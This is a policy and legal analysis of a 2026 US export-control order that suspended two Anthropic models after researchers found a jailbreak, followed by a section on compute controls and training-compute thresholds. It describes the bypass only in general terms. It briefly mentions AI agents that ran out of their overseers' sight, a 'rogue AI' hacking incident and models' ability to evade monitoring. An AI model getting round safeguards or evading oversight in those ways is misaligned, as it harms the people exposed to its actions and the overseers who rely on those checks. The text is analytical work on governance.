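Others would offer developers something in return for accepting scrutiny. In a 2025 paper on private governance, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers that declined could still release their models, so the scheme avoids prior restraint. It also relies less on scarce government expertise. However, certifiers may compete for customers by being lenient. Bullock expects this of any system in which developers choose and pay their auditors, unless a regulator can set standards and revoke licences. The July FRONTIER Act includes that supervision but shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which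 removes one reason for them to be strict.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that new AI legislation would have to survive a veto by a president whose administration says it prefers light regulation. Without a statute, federal control over release depends on developers' cooperation and on powers, such as export controls, that Congress created for other purposes.

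## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

Export controls are rules on what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian products that also have military uses. Before June 2026, BIS had applied these controls to AI almost entirely by restricting chip sales. On 12 June the department applied the controls to two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and by midnight nobody could use either model.

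### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with heavy safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

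At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, it required the company to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Under these rules, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

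Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. The R Street Institute points out that customers sign up with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everyone and left its other models running. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

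The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

### How an is-informed letter works

BIS normally restricts a product by publishing a rule that describes it in technical terms, often after inviting comments. An is-informed letter is much quicker. If BIS concludes that a certain kind of export carries an unacceptable risk of ending in a forbidden use, it can write privately to the exporter. Once the company "is informed", it cannot legally make those exports without a licence. The requirement applies only to that company.

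Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters usually concern specific customers, and public restrictions often follow. The June letter used the same method but was much broader than any earlier one.

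Congress made this speed possible by exempting most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires federal agencies to give notice, take comments and defend their reasoning in court. A company can still sue on the ground that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it has no right to a hearing first. BIS does not need other departments' agreement either. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the Anthropic letter and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so fewer officials have to agree to impose a licence requirement than to consider an application under it.

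Secrecy and speed make sense for chips, because a public proposal would give foreign buyers months to stockpile. They are harder to justify for a service that the provider can switch off centrally, though a government that feared an imminent attack would still want to move fast. The larger problem is that Anthropic and other developers had no published standard for how capable a model, or how serious a flaw in its safeguards, had to be before Commerce would act.

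### Is a model a controlled item?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the act, lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

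The order was lawful on those grounds only if the regulations covered the models, a foreigner's use of them counted as an export, and a rule about certain countries could support a ban on foreigners from every country.

The government has a respectable case on the first point. The regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as goods, and they apply to most American products and unpublished know-how, including many that appear on no control list. The weights most clearly count as technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself", and a rule from the last days of the Biden administration had put the weights of advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled innovation. The government could still control weights by other means, but no remaining category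 on the list plainly covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Lutnick's letter, however, was about the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown's lawyers believe Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item. Section 4817 describes an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

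Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on an exception for published software. That argument seems weaker for a hosted model like Fable 5, which millions of people could use but nobody outside the company could obtain a copy of, than for open-weight models, which the exception suits much better. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are published. Export law is therefore easiest to apply to hosted models, which their developers can already withdraw.

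### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order looks most vulnerable on the second point. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, without ever seeing the weights, the design or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing about the technology.

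BIS had also given the cloud industry three reassuring opinions. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised in a letter that a company renting out computing power over the internet is not exporting, since it ships nothing to the user, and need not ask customers their nationality. A 2011 opinion, summarised by DeButts (2014), held that a foreign employee does not receive an export of customers' data by maintaining a cloud company's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that no software is exported when foreigners run a program on an American server without downloading it. All three opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026, and businesses had relied on them for years.

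A government lawyer would reply that these opinions settle less than they seem to. The 2009 letter concerned customers who ran their own programs on rented machines, out of the provider's sight, whereas Anthropic supplies the capability itself. The 2014 opinion includes the caveat that "there may be export of technology in this context". Services were also never wholly exempt, since the 2009 letter warned that a provider who knows it is helping with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons may need a licence even if it exports nothing. However, that restriction depends on what the provider knows about a customer, and Lutnick's order applied to every foreign customer.

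Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The same regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the human-readable source code. Reconstruction is slow and difficult in both cases, so if the mere possibility of it does not make object code a release, it should not make a chatbot's answers one either.

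Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that the dangerous answers are themselves the export. A working method of attack might count as information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools, and the user certainly receives it. This theory avoids the problem of release, but it would justify stopping only those answers. To justify stopping every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

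Congress had been working on the assumption that export controls did not cover foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to such use, and its main target was Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). On 25 June, with the Anthropic order still in force, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the bill as a way to close a "dangerous loophole" in existing law. If the bill's supporters are right about the loophole, Commerce lacked the authority for its order. The inference isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed. The bill was still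 with the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

### From listed countries to the whole world

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Norway. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could be diverted to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. He did not say which uses he had in mind or what evidence he had.

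The best argument for a worldwide ban is that, if Anthropic cannot verify where its customers are or whom they work for, a ban limited to listed countries would stop only users who don't hide those facts. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted to use Fable 5, for example, would hide his location when registering. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services.

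But the same reasoning would let Commerce extend almost any rule about a few countries to all of them, and Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for that. The order also did not stop an American from asking one of the models a question and forwarding the answer abroad, as the R Street Institute observes. That route closed only because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality and shut the models down for Americans too, which Lutnick had not ordered.

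A different department might have tried sanctions law. The Treasury already restricts the supply of some cloud services to Russia, which shows that the government can regulate access when a statute supports it. However, the emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify.

Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a court in Washington to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week later Lutnick withdrew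 the controls, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case "was never just about Legion". No judge had ruled on any of the legal questions, so Commerce could send the same letter again with its legality still uncertain.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree on what started the dispute. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. They reworded a request so that the model did security work its filters should have blocked. Amazon's findings reached the government, and officials contacted Anthropic.

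The government's version comes mostly from David Sacks, a presidential adviser who previously ran White House AI policy. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it made a cyber weapon usable. In this account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks also said, according to Tom's Hardware, that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw. But an unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). By the official's account, patching Fable 5 would not have been enough.

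Anthropic gave its account the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

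After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported on 30 June that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding sound somewhat more serious than the first statement did. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

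Some outside evidence supports the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's research, described the technique as simple and said that people had done part of the work by hand. She thought the researchers had asked the model the kind of question that defenders ask every day. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports similar views of the reported bypasses from dozens of other practitioners. Most of these practitioners had not seen the government's evidence, though, and the comparison with rival models comes from Anthropic itself.

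The government has published neither Amazon's report nor its own analysis. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI, the department's testing centre, does such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and called them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied. Officials also reportedly feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. This would explain the reference to military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, but the claim comes from a single source and Anthropic says nobody raised it.

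The public record doesn't establish whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request, which matters as much as the bypass itself. The company has not published its account of those conversations. Refusing to withdraw a product over a flaw that competitors' products share could be sensible or reckless, depending on what officials had shown the company by then.

### What each side gave up

The first concession covered only Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model, and left Fable 5 under control. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. For a few days, a cabinet secretary therefore decided by name which organisations could use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)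 reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The letter of 30 June ended the controls in return for commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company's own announcement was more specific:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them.
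- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also causes Fable 5 to refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fortune (2026) interpreted the promise of early access as an attempt to settle security concerns in advance and avoid another delay.

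Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work is still needed to use it, and how easily others could discover it. The scale might have prevented some of the confusion in June. It would also favour Anthropic's view of the case, since a jailbreak scores low on the first measure when weaker models can do the same thing.

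Lutnick conceded less, as Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate" the decision and to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. The promises bind only Anthropic. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a more orderly process, in which BIS would define its concerns in technical terms and then publish a temporary control that every developer can read.

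Other developers understood the threat without receiving a letter. Asked in July why the next company would come forward voluntarily under the executive order signed on 2 June, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This was an unusually open official acknowledgement that the threat of restrictions can influence companies before BIS acts against them.

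### Critics and the case for acting early

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the effort. The signatories worried mainly about defenders, who use these models to find flaws before attackers do. The chief executive of one security company told SC Media that attackers, unlike defenders, do not obey such policies. Peter Swire, a specialist quoted by Scientific American, said that America's security suffers when its allies' power grids and banks are poorly protected. The magazine compared the order with the encryption controls of the 1990s, which set different rules for products sold at home and abroad until the Clinton administration relaxed the controls.

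Members of Congress were more often wary than hostile. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, 2026) that the administration was right to treat advanced hacking abilities as a security issue but should not disadvantage American companies and defenders. Senator Angus King, an independent, wanted to see the evidence because of the administration's known dislike of Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting. In August five Democratic senators conceded that officials "may have been responding to real security concerns", but complained that private, case-by-case decisions would push customers towards Chinese models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They noted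 that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubered after the shutdown, though this is evidence only of what investors expected customers to do.

Think-tank analysts made a similar point about reliability. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that customers would now see a risk of losing access to future OpenAI and Google models as well. The R Street Institute called the order an advertisement for other countries to build their own systems. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argued in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find substitutes, as happened with satellites and night-vision equipment, while loose ones let the technology reach adversaries. He also doubted that any patch would be permanent.

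Hoefer (2026) made the strongest argument for the government in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, though without endorsing the order. Hoefer distinguished two grounds for controlling a model. One is that the model adds to what adversaries can already do, which is the marginal-risk question and the basis of Anthropic's defence. The other is that the model has a dangerous capability, regardless of what else is available. The second ground would cover nearly every frontier model. But under the first, proof that a capability is new may arrive only after it has spread and can no longer be taken back.

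Hoefer's point applies less strongly to a hosted model than to published weights, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 at any time. It still applies somewhat, because users keep what they have already extracted and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official who saw one filter fail three days after launch might reasonably have wondered what testers would find in the next week.

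### Eighteen days of what protection?

Measured by speed alone, the order did very well on the timing test. If day 0 is 9 June, detection, decision and enforcement were all complete on day 3, compared with day 45 in the invented case used earlier. Enforcement took a few hours. Detection was partly luck. A company with no duty to look for this bypass found it after the government's testers had missed it in their pre-launch examination of Fable 5.

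The order's benefit depends on whose account is right. Suppose the bypass opened up hacking abilities that no other public model offered. No serious attack had occurred and no equivalent had appeared by day 3, so the order protected the public for the 18 days from then until the controls ended on day 21. By then the new classifier blocked the technique. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act, the repair was also a benefit of the order.

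If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could already do everything the bypass revealed before day 0, the order protected nobody, however fast Anthropic complied, because anyone who wanted those abilities could get them from another company throughout the 18 days. The published evidence favours this reading for the technique that Amazon reported. There is little published evidence about worse techniques that someone might have found in the meantime, and the government may have had information that it has not released.

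The order also hindered defensive work, whatever protection it gave. The Glasswing partners had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws, and even those on Lutnick's list lost access for two weeks. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June said the government needed the time to strengthen its own systems. The government has not reported what it repaired before Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

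## Compute access: withholding chips and cloud services

The June order took effect because Anthropic obeyed it and switched off its own models. A supplier of computing power can stop a model without the developer's help, either by refusing to sell chips or by closing the account under which the model runs. It can also keep a developer from getting enough chips to train a model.

### What makes compute controllable

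People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute comes from physical chips. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a chip can perform only a limited number of operations, so if one company is using all of them, nobody else can. Suppliers can measure those operations precisely. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph some of those buildings.

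These properties are useful to a government mainly because there are so few suppliers. Nvidia designs between 80 and 95 per cent of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, using machines that print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of those machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the data centres that most developers rent.

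| Supplier | What it can refuse | Who can order it to refuse | Rough time before a refusal affects a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Chip-making machines | The Dutch government, often at American urging | Years |
| TSMC | Manufacture of a chip | Taiwan, or the US where American technology is involved | A year or more |
| Nvidia and other designers | Sale of finished chips | The US Commerce Department | Months |
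| Cloud company or data-centre owner | Use of chips already installed | Its home government or a court | Hours |

The US Commerce Department claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In 2020 it used that authority to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

Refusals to supply are also least precise near the start of the supply chain. As Curl and Rozenshtein note, a ban on chip sales holds back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. A cloud company, by contrast, can close one customer's account without affecting the others.

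### Training a model and running one

Denying a developer the compute to train a model delays a future model, while denying it the compute to run an existing model can stop that model if it is hosted.

The Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison for AI chips, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer uses 40 per cent of that capacity, a reasonable figure for a large training run, each H100 contributes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train then needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for three months. Very few organisations can assemble that many chips, and none could do so without its suppliers noticing.

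Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An open-weight model with a trillion weights, each taking up half a byte, would be a 500-gigabyte file. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven are enough to load the model, and servers with eight are a standard product. To keep that model from a determined user, a government would have to keep every such server out of the user's reach, which is not realistic.

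A popular hosted model is more vulnerable to losing access to compute than either example suggests, because its developer needs tens of thousands of chips to serve millions of customers and could not quickly replace a large supplier.

A cloud company can also stop a developer from using its own models internally, which most other restrictions don't cover. In the OpenAI incident, whoever controlled the chips could have stopped the agents if they had known about them.

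### Chip export controls in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened them. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licence applications for such chips case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. In March, Curl and Rozenshtein described the policy as in flux.

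The controls cover chip-making equipment as well as chips, and the equipment rules may matter more in the long run. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because the controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

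The usual objection is that controls encourage the target to build its own chip industry and to get more out of the chips it has. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficiency of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for cheap and capable models, may be an unintended result of the restrictions. They also cite writers who think the fear of a stronger Chinese chip industry is overblown. Recent evidence on output supports those writers. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei could not meet demand in China, so for now a developer outside China that loses access to American chips can't easily turn to Huawei.

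### Checking customers and locating chips

An export ban on chips achieves less if the buyer can rent the same chips over the internet. One answer is to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must. President Trump ordered such a scheme in January 2021. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, added a duty to tell the government when foreign customers used computing power above certain thresholds. The Commerce Department proposed further reporting rules in 2024, covering cybersecurity and the results of safety tests. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein still described these measures as efforts and proposals.

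Cloud companies could take on such duties fairly cheaply because they already measure each customer's use for billing. Identifying the customer is the weak point, since a foreign developer can rent through a shell company. It can also divide its work among several providers so that none sees a large run.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further and extend export controls to remote use. There is a serious argument against extending them too broadly. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite, argue that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them, because a cloud provider can monitor how a customer uses the chips and cut off access, which a seller can't do once the chips are in China. If Congress blocked rentals while the Commerce Department kept licensing sales, the United States would give up the form of access that is easier to revoke.

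Chips could also have built-in checks on their location and use. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because a poor connection can cause the same delay as a long distance. Other designs would count the operations a chip performs and make it stop after a set number unless it receives a new digital key.

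The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed location checks for export-controlled chips. Curl and Rozenshtein describe hardware checks as a proposal that needs more technical research, and warn that such checks may drive buyers to other suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking features in a chip made for the Chinese market, which gives the warning some support. Nvidia denied having built such features.

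### Thresholds counted in operations

Governments also use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier models, and the proposed FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶. Models below a threshold may be exempt from a law's audits and emergency orders, though the threshold itself doesn't limit anyone's access to compute.

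Compute thresholds are practical because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model's hacking ability until the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends these thresholds as a first filter that regulators should update over time and combine with other measures.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 sets of tests into one capability score for each model, and related the score to training compute:

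*C = k × log F + b*

Here *C* is the capability score, *F* is the number of training operations and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, based on three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, is 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *b* rises by that amount and *C* stays the same, log *F* falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. The logarithm is natural, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e¹·⁷⁷, or about six, each year.

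A capability that took 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ (10²⁶ ÷ 6) after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 36) after two. The compute required falls below even the European threshold after roughly 15 months. The next table repeats the calculation for a slower rate and for the fastest rate that Ho and colleagues consider possible.

| Time since the first model | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Fiftyfold gain a year |
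|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| One year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

The uncertainty is very large. The three Llama families imply quite different values of *k*, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates of between about threefold and fourfold a year. Even at threefold, a threshold of 10²⁶ is badly out of date within two years.

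Ho and colleagues assume that improvements help small and large runs equally. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the possibility that most progress has come from methods that help mainly in very large runs, and gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations but multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If so, someone with a small cluster won't get all of a frontier developer's gains, and the figures in the lower rows are too low for them.

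### Capable models below the line

The problem already existed by December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The company clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

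"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to that post that the Mythos and Fable models could be above the line. A threshold at 10²⁶ might therefore have covered the two models in the June dispute, but it would have missed others that were at the frontier when they appeared.

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point in California and had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. The lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible, but developers keep their training figures secret. Outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's, so a regulator relying on their estimates would have done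 the same.

McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But the law's definition of a reportable incident also depends on the kind of harm, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable.

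It is also hard to decide which operations to count. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Developers now depend much more on later stages and on data that other models produce, and regulators often leave these out of the count. A small model distilled from a large one can appear to have used little compute because nobody counts the operations that went into the large one.

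Anthropic's data illustrate how a rule based on pre-training would miss later gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, can produce such gains. Kaplan warned that limiting only pre-training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors.

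Lowering the compute threshold gives regulators more models to oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Anthropic wants to lower the threshold instead, and the disagreement is about purpose. A regulator that wants to supervise the few most advanced developers should raise the threshold as they use more compute, but one that is worried about a fixed danger, such as the ability to break into a hospital's network, should lower it as that ability takes less compute. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ keeps pace with a fixed danger for about 15 months before the regulator has to cut it again.

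Compute is also spreading. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If each operation also achieves six times as much every year, the number of models of a given ability that the world could train grows about twentyfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the total, so much of this capacity is outside the companies that regulators watch most closely.

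### How far the controls hold back China

China is the hardest test for compute denial, since the United States has been trying to restrict its access for four years. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the buildings' power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90 per cent interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

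Cottier and Bye put Horinger's computing capacity at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated two weeks later, puts the American site at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which would make the figure nearer 5.5 per cent. On either estimate, the controls appear to have kept China well behind in the number and quality of its chips.

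The chip restrictions have not put dangerous models out of China's reach. If chips do useful work 40 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier, Horinger could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations a day and finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. Colossus 2 could finish it in two. In practice Horinger would take longer, because Huawei's chips are harder to use for training and the site also serves other customers. But after two years of sixfold annual gains, Horinger could train an equally capable model in a single day. A large gap in compute slows the country that is behind in the race for the best model, but it does much less to keep that country from reaching a capability the leader already has.

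A developer with one-fourteenth of a rival's compute would need about 18 months of sixfold yearly gains to match what the rival can do today. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by only some months in 2026. The two figures need not agree, because national compute totals are a poor guide to the compute used in any single training run. Smuggling, rented chips and distillation from American models may also have shortened the delay.

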